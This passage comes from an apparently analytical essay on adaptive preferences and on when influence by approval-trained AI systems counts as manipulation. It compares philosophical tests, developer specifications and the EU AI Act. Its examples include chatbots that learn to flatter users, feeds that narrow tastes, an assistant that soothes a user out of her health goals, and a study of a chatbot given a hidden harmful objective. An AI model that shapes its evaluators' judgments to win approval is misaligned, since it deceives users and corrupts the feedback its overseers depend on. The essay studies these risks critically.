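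Some adaptive preferences seem healthy, such as when a runner permanently injures her knee, takes up swimming and comes to love it. Bruckner (2009) argues in *In defense of adaptive preferences* that many adaptive preferences are fully rational and worth pursuing, and that the person's own appraisal separates them from the bad ones. The swimmer can think about how she came to love swimming and still be glad that she does. But if Aesop's fox admitted that he calls the grapes sour only because they are too high, he would have no reason left to think them sour. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* instead argues that some of these preferences are faulty because of an error in reasoning, in which people change the meaning of the reasons that support the new preference.

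The swimmer's case also suggests that the problem with the fox's preference lies in how it formed. A lack of alternatives can't be enough to make a preference bad, because the swimmer lacks them too. The content can't be the whole problem either, since plenty of people dislike grapes for ordinary reasons. The criteria for judging how a preference changed are a separate subject.

A person's situation can be bad even if nothing is wrong with her preferences. Suppose a woman whose family kept her out of school has no wish to study. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum developed the *capability approach*, which considers what people are able to do and be as well as how satisfied they are. On this view, the woman has lost something important, and her contentment doesn't make up for it. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) applies the same idea to AI systems that shape what their users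 want. It argues that satisfying an induced preference is not the same as flourishing, which it associates with commitments that people hold on good information, endorse on reflection and can revise. The difficulty with the capability approach is that someone other than the woman has to decide which abilities matter, and she may disagree.

Approval is also weaker evidence when alternatives are missing, because the person might have come to approve of whatever was left. One check is to bring the alternative back. If someone lowers the vine and the fox eats the grapes, he had only resigned himself to going without. Similarly, a company could offer users their old feed again and see who takes it. But this check wouldn't detect the change in Alice, who could have ordered a salad at any time.

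Bruckner's test also has the same weakness as meta-preferences, because a system can change the person's appraisal along with the preference.

### Choices that produce their own approval

Economists and lawyers have encountered the same problem with much weaker forms of influence. A *nudge* is a way of presenting a choice that steers people without removing any options, such as enrolling employees in a pension plan they are free to leave. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized the idea in 2008, proposed that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves."

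Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, explains where this standard works and where it runs into difficulty. It works for Luke, who has heart disease, wants to take his medication but sometimes forgets, and is glad to get his doctor's reminders. Mary's case is harder because she prefers whichever health plan is her default, whether it is a cheap one with limited coverage or an expensive one with better coverage. Thomas, who is seriously ill, will have an operation if his doctor stresses what he could lose without it, and refuse it if the doctor stresses what he could lose by having it. He follows the advice in both cases.

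Mary's approval is weak evidence of which plan is better for her. Suppose a plan has a 50% chance of suiting her, and she would approve of 90% of suitable plans and 30% of unsuitable ones. Her approval then raises the chance that the plan suits her to 75%. If she would approve of 90% of both, the chance stays at 50%, however sincere she is. In *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, Collins quotes the economist Robert Sugden making a related point about Thomas. Thomas's judgment of what makes him better off depends on how the doctor presents the choice, so the doctor can't use that judgment to decide how to present it.

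Sunstein accepts that choosing between Mary's plans requires some other test. He suggests looking directly at people's welfare, or at what well-informed people pick when they have to choose for themselves. This is sensible for health plans, since researchers can find people who chose without a default. It would be harder to do for a feed that has already influenced most of the people researchers might ask.

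Sunstein also argues that the standard remains useful because it rules out anything people dislike afterward. For example, an employer may put salads at the front of the cafeteria only if the staff turn out to like them. This does protect people from an influencer who can only rearrange a cafeteria. But it protects them less as the influencer gets better at changing them, because they would reject fewer outcomes. Sunstein seems uneasy about this himself, and recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the broken hero loves Big Brother.

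Some choices change people far more than a default does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes experiences, such as falling in love for the first time, that teach people something they couldn't have learned otherwise and change their core preferences. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, argue that the standard gives no unique answer for such choices, because people might be happy whichever way they choose. They think looking directly at welfare may settle the choice, but they acknowledge serious questions about whether such different lives can be compared.

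Even sincere and well-informed approval can be a bad reason for a choice. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2023) adapts an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Harman. Deborah wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. Waiting three months would avoid this risk. If she conceives now, she will love that child and wouldn't exchange them for the healthy one she might have had. She will be glad she didn't wait, but this doesn't seem a good reason to conceive now.

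### Weighing a person's successive selves

Asking people both before and after the change helps, but it isn't enough. The earlier Alice would object to the soothing, and Deborah would now prefer to wait. Pettigrew shows why more is needed, using two versions of a man who is deciding whether to adopt a child. The numbers measure how much he values each life as a whole. If he doesn't adopt, he keeps his earlier values.

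| Case | When he judges | Child-free life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy parent | Before | 12 | 8 |
| | After adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent | Before | 120 | 128 |
| | After adopting | 8 | 12 |

The unhappy parent prefers parenthood both before and after he adopts, so he passes the test. He would even satisfy the stricter rule that every possible self must agree. Yet adopting takes him from a life he values at 120 to one he values at 12. He would be better off staying child-free, even with a slight regret.

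Pettigrew's solution is the weighted combination of values mentioned earlier. The present self chooses on behalf of past, present and future selves, valuing each possible life at the weighted average of the values that the selves within it give it. The chooser should normally give every self some weight, though he may ignore one whose values he finds morally abhorrent. He may owe extra weight to a past self who made sacrifices for his benefit, or to future selves whom the decision affects most. Otherwise he may favor his present self, as people favor themselves and those close to them.

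If the present self gets three-quarters of the weight and the future parent gets a quarter, the value of adopting is

happy parent: (3/4 × 8) + (1/4 × 128) = 38

unhappy parent: (3/4 × 128) + (1/4 × 12) = 99

Staying child-free is worth 12 for the happy parent and 120 for the unhappy one, so only the happy parent should adopt. Pettigrew's revised test allows a nudge only if these averages favor it both before and after, so it would let a government nudge the happy parent into adopting. This is a little surprising, because he introduces that nudge as one that seems illegitimate.

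The result depends on how highly the future parent values adoption. With these weights, any later value above 24 would favor adoption, and at 128 the present self could prevent it only by holding more than 29/30 of the weight. A system that can choose the later self's level of enthusiasm can therefore override the present self's preference. With the same weights, soothing Alice into liking fast food scores only 3, compared with 8 for good healthy meals. But if the assistant could make her adore fast food and rate it at 30, the score would rise to 8.25.

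Rescaling the numbers would stop the system from winning by creating enthusiasm. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, discusses several ways to compare values between selves, including a *Zero-One Rule*, under which each self's worst outcome counts as 0 and its best as 1. The happy parent's enthusiasm then can't exceed 1, and adopting scores 1/4 while staying child-free scores 1. But both of the unhappy parent's selves rank parenthood first, so adopting scores 1 and staying child-free scores 0. Rescaling therefore brings back the bad advice that the weighted average was meant to avoid.

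The weights are another weak point. Pettigrew says that people often give less weight to future selves they don't identify with, and that many people have never settled on any weights. An assistant could encourage Alice to see the relaxed version of herself as the real one, and so lead her to give that self more weight.

Pettigrew's answer is that someone who hasn't set their weights may be nudged only if there is strong evidence that, left to consider the matter, they would set weights that favor the nudge. He also thinks it is wrong for a government, or perhaps any actor with great power over someone's life, to shape that person's ends in ways they would not have chosen. These conditions would rule out much of what Alice's assistant might do, but the protection comes from limits on who may shape a person and owes little to the weighted average.

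Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, gives the earlier self much less say. In his example, you know that you will prefer being single if you marry, and being married if you stay single. Bykvist argues that what matters is how you feel about a life while you are leading it, not how you would have felt about it had you never led it. On this view, if you would rate married life at 5 while married and single life at 7 while single, you should stay single, even though you will sometimes wish you had married.

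This gives the right answer for the unhappy parent, whose life as a parent is worth 12 to him, while the life he would otherwise lead is worth 120. It would also spare the reluctant poet. But it favors soothing Alice, because she rates fast food at 9 when she lives on it and good healthy meals at 8 when she lives on them.

Bykvist asks how a person should choose their own future, and people have only limited control over what they will come to enjoy. A system with much more control that followed the same rule would create whichever self is easiest to please.

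### When the later self understands more

Later approval can still be good evidence, especially when the earlier self was in a poor position to judge. A child who hates learning to read doesn't know what reading will make possible. Hopelessness is a symptom of depression, so a depressed patient may be sure that therapy can't help. Someone addicted to alcohol may have forgotten what an ordinary sober week is like. It would be odd to give these earlier judgments the same authority as the later ones.

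Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that when preferences change because someone has learned something, the later preferences are better informed, and an assistant can reasonably try to serve them. They distinguish this from genuine value change, which can come from drift, a decision or a transformation, and which leaves the later preferences no more informed or rational than the earlier ones. Later approval therefore deserves extra trust only when the change came from learning, and only on matters the person has learned about.

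Education and therapy have the further advantage that they often fail to win approval. Many adults think their Latin lessons were a waste of time, and some patients leave therapy disappointed. Because teachers and therapists can't guarantee gratitude, receiving it is some evidence that they helped. A school that could make every pupil grateful would lose this evidence, just as Mary's approval isn't evidence for a plan if she would approve of any plan. There are also facts to check, such as whether the child can read and whether the patient can work again.

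People who recover from addiction often wanted to change beforehand. Sunstein describes Ted, a smoker who wishes he had never started. The pictures of disease on cigarette packets upset him so much that he quits, and he is glad he did. His later approval confirms a judgment he had already made, so it doesn't have to justify the change by itself. Such cases may be common. In Sunstein's online survey of about 200 people, 70% said they had some problem with self-control.

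The question is harder when people can't yet see why the new value is worth having. In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard gives the example of a student who takes a music class hoping to come to love classical music. The student can't yet hear most of what makes the music good, so she relies on substitute reasons, such as wanting a good grade, which she knows are substitutes. Callard calls these reasons *proleptic* because they anticipate the better reasons the student will have if she succeeds. The student treats her future self as the better judge and works to become that person.

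In a similar case from Pettigrew's book, Giang values seriousness in everything but would like to value frivolity a little more, so he considers spending more time with his friend Gail, who seems to get the balance right. If he comes to enjoy her jokes, his approval will complete something he began. Alice was an aspirant too, since she asked the assistant to help her live more healthily. The later Alice approves of how things turned out as sincerely as the later Giang would, but her approval comes from the defeat of that project.

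Aspiration can't account for every good change, because most children start school without aspiring to anything it teaches. Outside influence can also produce aspiration. A feed that shows a teenager little except bodybuilders may give him the ambition to look like them, and then sell him a training plan. Like the music student, he would be working toward a value he doesn't yet fully grasp, but his ambition would have come from outside him, like the cravings that Galbraith's demons instill.

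Later disapproval can be just as misleading. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Cheragh, is deciding whether to write a novel. The book would meet her present standards, but writing it would raise those standards, and she would then wish she hadn't written it. Her disappointment would come partly from having become a better judge of novels. An assistant that aimed to maximize her satisfaction with the finished book would have reason to praise every draft to keep her standards from rising.

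## What makes influence on an evaluator legitimate?

An assistant that praises every draft of Cheragh's novel and an editor who explains what is wrong with each draft will both change how she judges her own writing. She may be grateful to either or neither, but most people would trust her judgment of novels more after a year with the editor. When a system is scored by a person's approval, its influence on that person is *legitimate* if it leaves their later judgment fit to serve as a standard. *Manipulation* is influence that is illegitimate because of how it works. Philosophers, computer scientists and lawmakers have proposed tests for manipulation that classify the same cases differently.

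### Ruling out all influence

The strictest position is that a system should not influence its evaluators at all. Engineers would then not need a list of good and bad changes. They wouldn't have to decide whether Diana's trainer is better than Bob's feed, because the rule forbids both. A company also couldn't pass off its own tastes as improvements to its users.

But a chatbot that answers questions can't follow this rule. Someone who asks whether it will rain gains a new belief, and someone who asks for help choosing between two jobs may end up caring more about the commute. Wording matters too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) mentions evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation when told that 90% of patients survive it than when told that 10% die. A surgeon who gives both figures still has to choose which to say first.

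The rule also requires a picture of the person without any influence, and no such person exists. In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) call the uninfluenced decision-maker a fiction, since everyone's choices depend partly on other people. The easiest substitute is the person as they were at the start. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) object that people change without being manipulated, and that many changes are good, such as when a news service keeps its readers informed.

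Teaching and therapy exist to change people, so the rule would bar both. It would also stop a laboratory from telling its paid raters how to rate, as OpenAI did when it trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI told its raters to put helpfulness to the user first when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same person could therefore rank the same two answers differently under the two sets of instructions.

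A milder rule would allow only rational persuasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a radical conclusion that few people would accept. For example, a parent who asks a child how she would feel if someone took her toys appeals more to feeling than to argument, and hardly anyone thinks this is manipulative.

Deliberately influencing someone can be wrong even when some influence is unavoidable, though some people argue otherwise. The encyclopedia gives the example of a man on a crowded subway train. He is bound to bump into other passengers, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for the same job out of the door just as it closes. Similarly, a feed has to show people something, but that doesn't justify picking posts for their effect on what people will want next month.

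### Five cases

A useful test has to separate acceptable influence from manipulation without condemning everything. These five cases all involve a change in how someone judges things:

- A teacher gives a student a sound argument that the suffering of animals matters, and the student stops enjoying veal.
- A client thinks every mistake at work proves that she is a failure. Her therapist suggests treating mistakes as information, and she begins to judge her working days more kindly.
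- A chatbot trained on thumbs-up votes praises whatever a user writes. After some months he expects this much praise and finds honest critics unfair.
- A music feed trained on listening time plays a woman with broad tastes more and more of one genre, until she enjoys little else.
- A laboratory's guidelines tell paid raters to mark down confident errors, and the raters come to dislike answers that sound surer than they should.

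### Influence that people can't see

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as "imposing a hidden or covert influence on another person's decision-making." They contrast it with persuasion, which openly offers people reasons or incentives to weigh, and with coercion, which leaves people only one acceptable option. Someone who has been manipulated doesn't fully understand why he acted as he did, unlike someone who hands over his wallet at gunpoint.

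Susser and colleagues illustrate this with a man who loves martinis. In one version, friends who know he shouldn't drink parade excellent martinis in front of him. He can see what they are doing and weigh the temptation like any other, so they haven't manipulated him, even if he gives in. In another version, he plans to spend the evening drinking, although he agrees that he shouldn't. Different friends secretly arrange for him to come across articles about the calories in alcohol, and he decides not to drink. Susser and colleagues say these friends did manipulate him, because the test concerns the method of influence, and a good result doesn't excuse hiding it.

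Sunstein objects that "hidden" is too hard to define. If a government puts graphic health warnings on cigarette packets, must it also explain the psychology that makes them work? Susser and colleagues reply that people can manage with reliable assumptions. A smoker can guess that health officials want to inform him and discourage him from smoking. The warnings would be hidden influence if the alcohol industry had bribed the officials to push smokers toward drinking.

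This reply helps with the case of the flattering chatbot. People normally assume that whoever praises their work would have been less kind about worse work. A chatbot that praises everything breaks this assumption. The user knows he is talking to a machine and can see the praise, but he can't easily find out that it would praise anything unless he submits bad work as a test.

The definition leaves out open pressure, such as nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among the ordinary examples of manipulation. Susser and colleagues answer that such pressure is coercion if a person can't resist it, and that a person who can resist but doesn't has acted for bad reasons. They may be right about what the words mean. But an app that hides nothing and asks for five stars every time someone opens it will eventually get ratings that mean very little.

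Intent is a bigger difficulty, because Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation requires someone to hide the influence intentionally. Perhaps nobody at the music company wanted to narrow anyone's taste, and nobody at the chatbot company wanted its product to flatter users. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) points out that accounts treating manipulation as trickery have the same problem. It adds that unintended manipulation may become a greater danger than people deliberately using AI to manipulate others.

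Philosophers can drop the requirement that manipulation be intentional, or say that machines manipulate only in a looser sense. Michael Klenk, a philosopher, instead defines manipulation as careless influence, in which the influencer disregards whether the method shows the other person any reason to do, think or feel as the influencer wishes. This definition fits approval-trained systems fairly well. A thumbs-up adds the same reward whether the reply gave the user a good reason to approve or merely pleased them, so the training is careless in Klenk's sense unless the developers correct for this.

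### Influence that goes around reasoning

Another old idea is that manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning. The clearest example would be a subliminal message that made people buy a drink without thinking about it, if such messages worked as well as popular accounts suggest. But if manipulation has to bypass reasoning this completely, almost no influence counts as manipulation. Even the flattering chatbot's praise wouldn't count, because the user thinks about it, often at length.

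A looser version of the test rules out any non-rational influence, which is too broad. A candidate who wears a suit to an interview hopes to make an impression, although the suit is little evidence of how she will work. If defenders of the test allow some appeals to emotion, they need another rule to tell good appeals from bad ones, which is what the test was supposed to provide.

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) applies the idea to deception, which it says always circumvents rational decision-making. This isn't quite right, because a lie can instead give sound reasoning a false premise. A traveler who believes a lie that his train is not running may reason perfectly well and take the bus.

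In more recent accounts, manipulation therefore uses people's reasoning but makes it go wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Massimo Renzo describes it as intentionally exploiting people's ability to act for reasons to make them respond to those reasons badly. Robert Noggle says a manipulator tries to make people fall short of the ideals of having true beliefs, paying attention to what matters for the choice, and feeling emotions that suit the situation.

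The flattering chatbot falls short of these ideals because the user's confidence exceeds the quality of his writing. Whether the therapist meets them depends on the facts about her client. Most people's mistakes at work don't prove that they are failures, so the client's calmer view is also more accurate. But if the client were a pharmacist who kept mixing up doses, the same reframing would remove alarm that she ought to feel.

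The music feed is harder to judge, because a taste for one genre isn't false. Repetition has no bearing on whether the music is good, but it is also how people come to love the songs their parents played in the car. The encyclopedia notes that accounts of this kind still have to specify which reasons count, and it isn't clear that any reasons count for taste.

### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

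The 2023 paper by Carroll and colleagues describes four features that existing definitions combine in different ways. It doesn't choose one definition, but it explains how researchers might measure each feature.

The *incentive* is the influence incentive described earlier, which a system can have without acting on it. Manipulation doesn't strictly require an incentive, because an untrained system with random settings could, by an extraordinary fluke, do everything a manipulator does.

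In the paper's sense, a system has *intent* if researchers can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behavior will affect some objective. This doesn't require consciousness, and Carroll and colleagues stress that it doesn't excuse the designers. Researchers could test for intent by changing what the system's actions achieve and seeing whether it adapts. Suppose a music feed has been narrowing a listener's taste by playing one genre over and over, and the repetition stops having that effect. If the feed switches to another method that does narrow the listener's taste, the narrowing looks planned, but if it carries on as before, the narrowing was more likely a side effect.

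*Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Researchers could ask people whether they are aware of this, but the question may suggest an answer, and even the designers may not know what their system is doing. Carroll and colleagues suggest instead measuring how well people understand how the system works.

The paper cites a definition by which an action harms someone if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. Applying this definition requires estimating how she would have developed without the system and deciding which version of her should define "better off". Some influence that looks manipulative may also do good. For example, making organ donation the default greatly increases registrations, partly because people don't bother to change a default.

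These features are more useful to an auditor than the single word "manipulation". The teacher's influence is intentional, but it is open and harmless. The feed has an incentive and is fairly covert, but its intent and harm are in doubt. Two people can agree on all of this and still disagree about whether the feed manipulates its listener, because one cares most about what was hidden from the listener and the other about whether anyone intended the influence.

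### What the person wants from the change

The tests so far judge the influence from outside. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) also considers what the person wants. It describes preferences about which preferences to have, and *preference-change preferences*, which are about how preferences form. For example, Diana might want to come to enjoy exercise through a few hard weeks at the gym rather than through hypnosis. If a trainer hypnotized her, she would enjoy exercise as she wanted, but the change would have happened in a way she had rejected.

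Franklin and colleagues see good reason to prefer methods that aren't manipulative, are meant to serve the person's best interest and help with the person's own goals. They cite a philosophical argument against subliminal methods, which is that people who don't know how they got a preference can't correctly understand why they have it. On that view, learning and deliberately shaping one's own character are acceptable, but induced addiction is not.

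This test has the advantage that it can treat the same technique differently for different people. A smoker could object to being hypnotized by his dentist without being asked, but not to a session he booked with a hypnotist. The test gives little guidance when people have no view on the influence, and few listeners have considered how they would like a feed to shape their taste. Franklin and colleagues also warn that a weak preference about one's preferences shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary one.

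In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, Ammann judges the legitimacy of a change in someone's values by how it came about, not by whether the new values are good. An election can similarly be fair and still produce a bad government. Ammann proposes testing how far the person determined the process, and whether she could slow, stop or redirect it.

Three people in the essays come to love jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something, so he goes to concerts and listens carefully for weeks. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and coercive persuasion on its members. Finley had no opinion about jazz until a recommender system supplied a long run of videos about it. Daniel's change seems legitimate and Elsa's doesn't. Finley's falls in between. Nobody forced Finley to watch, but Finley never set out to like jazz, and a feed can make watching compulsive.

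Sometimes people have good reason to give up the power to stop. An addict may choose a clinic because it won't let her leave on the worst night. Ammann is wary of allowing too much on these grounds, and accepts that the test will rule out some good changes. It would forbid pressing a button that made everyone peaceful, unless people could retain control over the process. The essays also treat preventing a legitimate change as a wrong. It would be wrong, for example, if the music feed kept the woman from discovering opera when she had been about to.

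### What the person would choose with more information

*Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (Tarsney, 2024) proposes a test that doesn't require knowing whether a machine has intentions. Under this test, an AI system's statement is manipulative if it leads people away from the choices they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, where they have all the relevant information and enough time to think. A statement is deceptive if it leads people away from the beliefs they would endorse under those conditions.

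The conditions are only semi-ideal so that researchers can create them, or something close. Suppose a chatbot advises people on whether to pay to publish their own novels. Without advice, 40 in every 100 would pay. In a similar group given honest sales figures and a week to think, 20 in every 100 would. If the chatbot's praise raises the number to 60, it has moved people away from what they would choose with better information. If a frank reply lowers it to 25, it has moved them closer. Researchers can make this comparison without knowing what the chatbot intended, even if neither reply contained a false statement.

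Tarsney's test deliberately doesn't depend on what is really good for people. A developer who used that standard could justify exaggerating the health benefits of exercise to get people moving, and would in effect be promoting its own values. Under Tarsney's test, Diana's trainer may encourage her but may not exaggerate. Tarsney also holds AI systems to a stricter standard than people. We tolerate advertisers who mention one safety award and leave out a competitor's better one because we expect it and because no advertiser is much cleverer than all of its customers, whereas a future AI system might be.

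The test works best where information makes a difference. Sales figures can help someone decide whether to pay a printer, but the woman with the music feed couldn't learn from any amount of information which genres she ought to enjoy. The result also depends on when researchers run the test. A well-informed Alice would choose the healthy meals before the soothing but the burger afterward, even with a week to think.

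### How the tests judge the five cases

| Test | Teacher's argument | Therapist's reframing | Flattering chatbot | Narrowing feed | Rater guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No influence at all | Illegitimate | Illegitimate | Illegitimate | Illegitimate | Illegitimate |
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Legitimate | Legitimate | Hidden, but manipulation only if intended | Hidden, but manipulation only if intended | Legitimate |
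| Spoiled reasoning | Legitimate | Legitimate if the new view is accurate | Illegitimate | Unclear | Legitimate |
| Four features (Carroll and colleagues) | Intent only | Intent only | Incentive, covertness, probable harm | Incentive, covertness, doubtful harm | Intent, done openly |
| Wishes about one's own change (Franklin and colleagues) | Legitimate for most people | Legitimate, since she sought it | Illegitimate for most people | Most people have no view | Legitimate as part of the job |
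| Self-determined process (Ammann) | Legitimate | Legitimate | Doubtful | Mixed | Legitimate if raters can question them or leave |
| Choice with information and time (Tarsney) | Legitimate | Probably legitimate | Illegitimate | Unclear | Probably legitimate |

Only a ban on all influence would rule out the teacher's influence, which is a good reason to reject that ban. The substantive disagreements are about the chatbot and the feed.

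With the chatbot, people mostly agree about the facts but disagree about whether manipulation requires intent. That disagreement may matter less over time. A developer may not have intended the flattery at first, but once it knows about the flattery and keeps it because the ratings are good, it has chosen it and has little defense even under a test that requires intent.

The tests disagree about the feed for a different reason. The woman's taste in music is part of θ, so no outside fact could make it wrong. The remaining complaint is about the process, because she didn't choose the direction in which her taste changed and may not have noticed it. That complaint matters most here, though it is milder than what most people mean by "manipulation."

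The rater guidelines pass nearly every test, but a laboratory could just as openly tell its raters to reward flattery. The raters would know what it was doing, be paid and be free to leave, so they would have no complaint. The tests protect raters from manipulation, but they don't show whether the guidelines set a good standard.

Influencing raters through guidelines is tolerable because the system should ultimately please the users they represent, not the raters themselves. Guidelines are more like the calibration of an instrument, and those users have a stake in how it is done. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, points out that companies train models on the preferences of a few thousand people and then serve billions. If 60% of raters like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, training on the average already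 favors directness. If guidelines told every rater to prefer directness, the preference of the 40% would no longer appear in the data at all.

Ordinary users differ from raters because their satisfaction is the goal. If a company's welcome screen taught new users to value friendly replies above correct ones, it would be as open as the rater guidelines, but it would change what satisfies them.

### When the influence also shapes the consent

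The hardest objection to these tests, which meta-preferences also faced, is that a system can shape the answers. By the time anyone asks Elsa, she may be glad that she joined the cult and say that she chose every step. Relying on reflection doesn't avoid this problem either. Franklin and colleagues point out that people may or may not value calm, informed reflection, since some feel that their true preferences come out in emotional moments. A chatbot that persuaded a user to trust his gut would also have persuaded him to reject what he would conclude after a week of careful thought.

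One answer is to ask people before the influence begins. Alice had told her assistant to refuse her later requests, so the soothing violated a wish that it can't have produced. This argument is strong in her case. But if people have used a feed for ten years, any wishes they had before it are at least ten years old, and someone who agrees in advance to be changed may not understand what she is agreeing to.

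Another reply is to ask people away from the system, after a break and with information from other sources. This helps with pressure and passing moods, but not with lasting changes in the person.

A better reply relies less on what the changed person says and more on facts about the process. An outsider can check whether the chatbot's statements were true, whether the company disclosed what it was training for, and whether a user could switch the feed off. An outsider can also check what the cult put in Elsa's drink, which her gratitude doesn't change.

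Somebody still has to decide which facts matter, and other people have influenced that judge, as they have everyone. It is enough that the system under examination didn't shape the judge's standards. That is much easier to arrange than freedom from all influence, at least while plenty of people don't use the system.

None of these replies gives grounds to condemn a change that was open, truthful, reversible and agreed to beforehand by the person. Suppose Alice's assistant had warned her that its reassurance might make her stop caring about her diet, and she had told it to go ahead. She might still be worse off by her earlier standards, but it would be hard to say the assistant had manipulated her.

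### Does disclosing the influence weaken it?

If manipulation works because people don't see it, exposing it should make it much less effective. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 488 people who sought advice from a chatbot that was secretly pursuing a harmful objective. For some participants, an interface identified the chatbot's manipulative tactics during the conversation, explained how they might work and tracked its hidden incentives. The others had the same kind of conversation without this information.

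People who saw the disclosures shifted their beliefs toward the chatbot's objective 78% less than people who did not. They also rated the advice as more biased and the chatbot as less ethical, reliable and well-intentioned. This matters for any system scored by approval, because the manipulative chatbot would have scored higher without the disclosures.

The result doesn't show that a simple label would be enough. Smith and colleagues review earlier work in which disclosure alone failed or backfired. Some people gave biased advice too much weight after a disclosure, some felt more pressure to follow advice they distrusted, and some recognized manipulation but behaved no differently. The researchers therefore added explanations and ran a trial with 12 people to find out what users would read. Participants noticed short tags on individual messages but mostly ignored a detailed side panel.

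Every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the comparison can't show how the same warnings would affect people talking to an honest one. If the warnings also made people dismiss good advice, some of the 78% would reflect general distrust. The interface's task was also easier than it would be in practice, because the researchers had given the chatbot its hidden objective. A system that learned to flatter through training has no such instruction to disclose.

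### The tests in developers' rules and in law

Developers and lawmakers have mostly combined several of these tests. *Claude’s Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, sets out how its chatbot should behave. Claude is meant to be helpful "while avoiding actions that are unsafe, unethical, or deceptive." In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, the blogger thezvi lists the properties that make up honesty in the document, with being non-manipulative listed separately from being non-deceptive.

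Under the constitution's main test for manipulation, Claude should not exploit people's psychological weaknesses or bypass their rational agency, and may appeal to emotion only where the appeal is accurate and relevant. Dependence on the chatbot is judged by whether the person would endorse it on reflection. Claude should also suspect that something is wrong if it would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. This warning sign is likely to catch a deliberate scheme but may miss habitual flattery, because a model that flatters out of habit may have nothing it is reluctant to disclose.

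OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, gives more weight to the purpose of the influence. The February 2025 version forbids the model from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda, and counts psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis as steering. A chatbot may flatter users without having an agenda, so a separate rule against sycophancy has to cover flattery. When OpenAI first published the Spec in 2024, it said the document was partly meant to guide the people who label its training data. The rules on how models may influence people therefore also shape how these labelers judge responses.

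Franklin and colleagues quote the 2021 draft of Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, which deals with manipulation. The draft banned "subliminal techniques" that materially distort a person's behavior and cause physical or psychological harm. It covered only techniques that were both covert and harmful, so it left out anything done in plain view. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) also proposed a definition of deception, covering a system's intentional acts to create a misleading impression in order to distort a user's understanding, preferences or behavior, where significant harm was likely.

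The final article, which has applied since February 2025, adds purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to subliminal ones. The technique must have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting behavior by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The concern with informed decisions resembles Tarsney's test, but Tarsney doesn't require harm.

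*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reads the article as prohibiting only manipulation that is intentional, subliminal and appreciably harmful, so that accurate but misleading chatbot answers would usually escape it. That reading is too narrow, because the article also covers a technique's "effect", and according to the Act's preamble the harm need not be intended. Still, a technique that isn't subliminal has to be "purposefully" manipulative or deceptive, so some misleading answers may escape the ban. In its non-binding guidelines of February 2025, the European Commission accepts that a system can fall under the ban after learning manipulative techniques in training, even if no person intended it.

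The preamble protects lawful psychological treatment, so an AI therapist that followed medical standards and had the client's consent could offer the reframing. A flattering chatbot might break the law if its praise led someone to quit his job for a hopeless novel, but probably not if it only made him vain. The music feed is almost certainly legal, because Article 5(1)(a) concerns distorted behavior and harmful decisions, and a woman who has come to enjoy only one kind of music may not have made a harmful decision.

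## Can a system be built with no incentive to change its evaluators?

Laws against manipulation deal with systems that already influence people. Engineers could instead try to train a system so that it never gains by changing anyone. Whether this is possible depends on what counts as an incentive. Under the broad definition used by Carroll and colleagues, a system has an incentive to influence someone if every policy with the best score makes the person's preferences develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. The definition based on the causal influence diagrams described earlier is narrower because it requires that changing the person be a means of raising the score.

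Suppose a music service plays a listener her favorite songs, and her taste slowly drifts toward them. If the service gains nothing from the drift, it has an incentive to change her only in the broad sense. In theory, engineers can remove the narrow kind of incentive in several ways. The broad kind is much harder to remove, because most of the useful things a system does for people also change them a little.

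### Shortening the horizon

The simplest proposal is to train a system on immediate reward only. Some researchers recommended such myopic systems, others found examples in which a myopic system still gains from influence, and a YouTube researcher suggested that a longer time horizon could remove some bad incentives. Carroll and colleagues explain the disagreement by separating three effects of the horizon.

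A short training horizon limits the ways a system can learn to influence people. If it takes twenty conversations to talk someone into a new political outlook, a system trained over a horizon of five conversations can't complete the plan during training, so it can't learn that the plan leads to reward. For the same reason, it can't learn to teach a difficult subject over twenty lessons.

A short horizon also leaves the system less time to benefit from a change. Carroll and colleagues consider a person with two possible evaluative states, original and changed. A particular action always moves the person into the changed state, and nothing moves them back. Suppose the system can get more reward per step, averaged over the long run, from the changed person than it ever could from the original one. They prove that, if the horizon is long enough, every best policy under real-time evaluation then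 changes the person.

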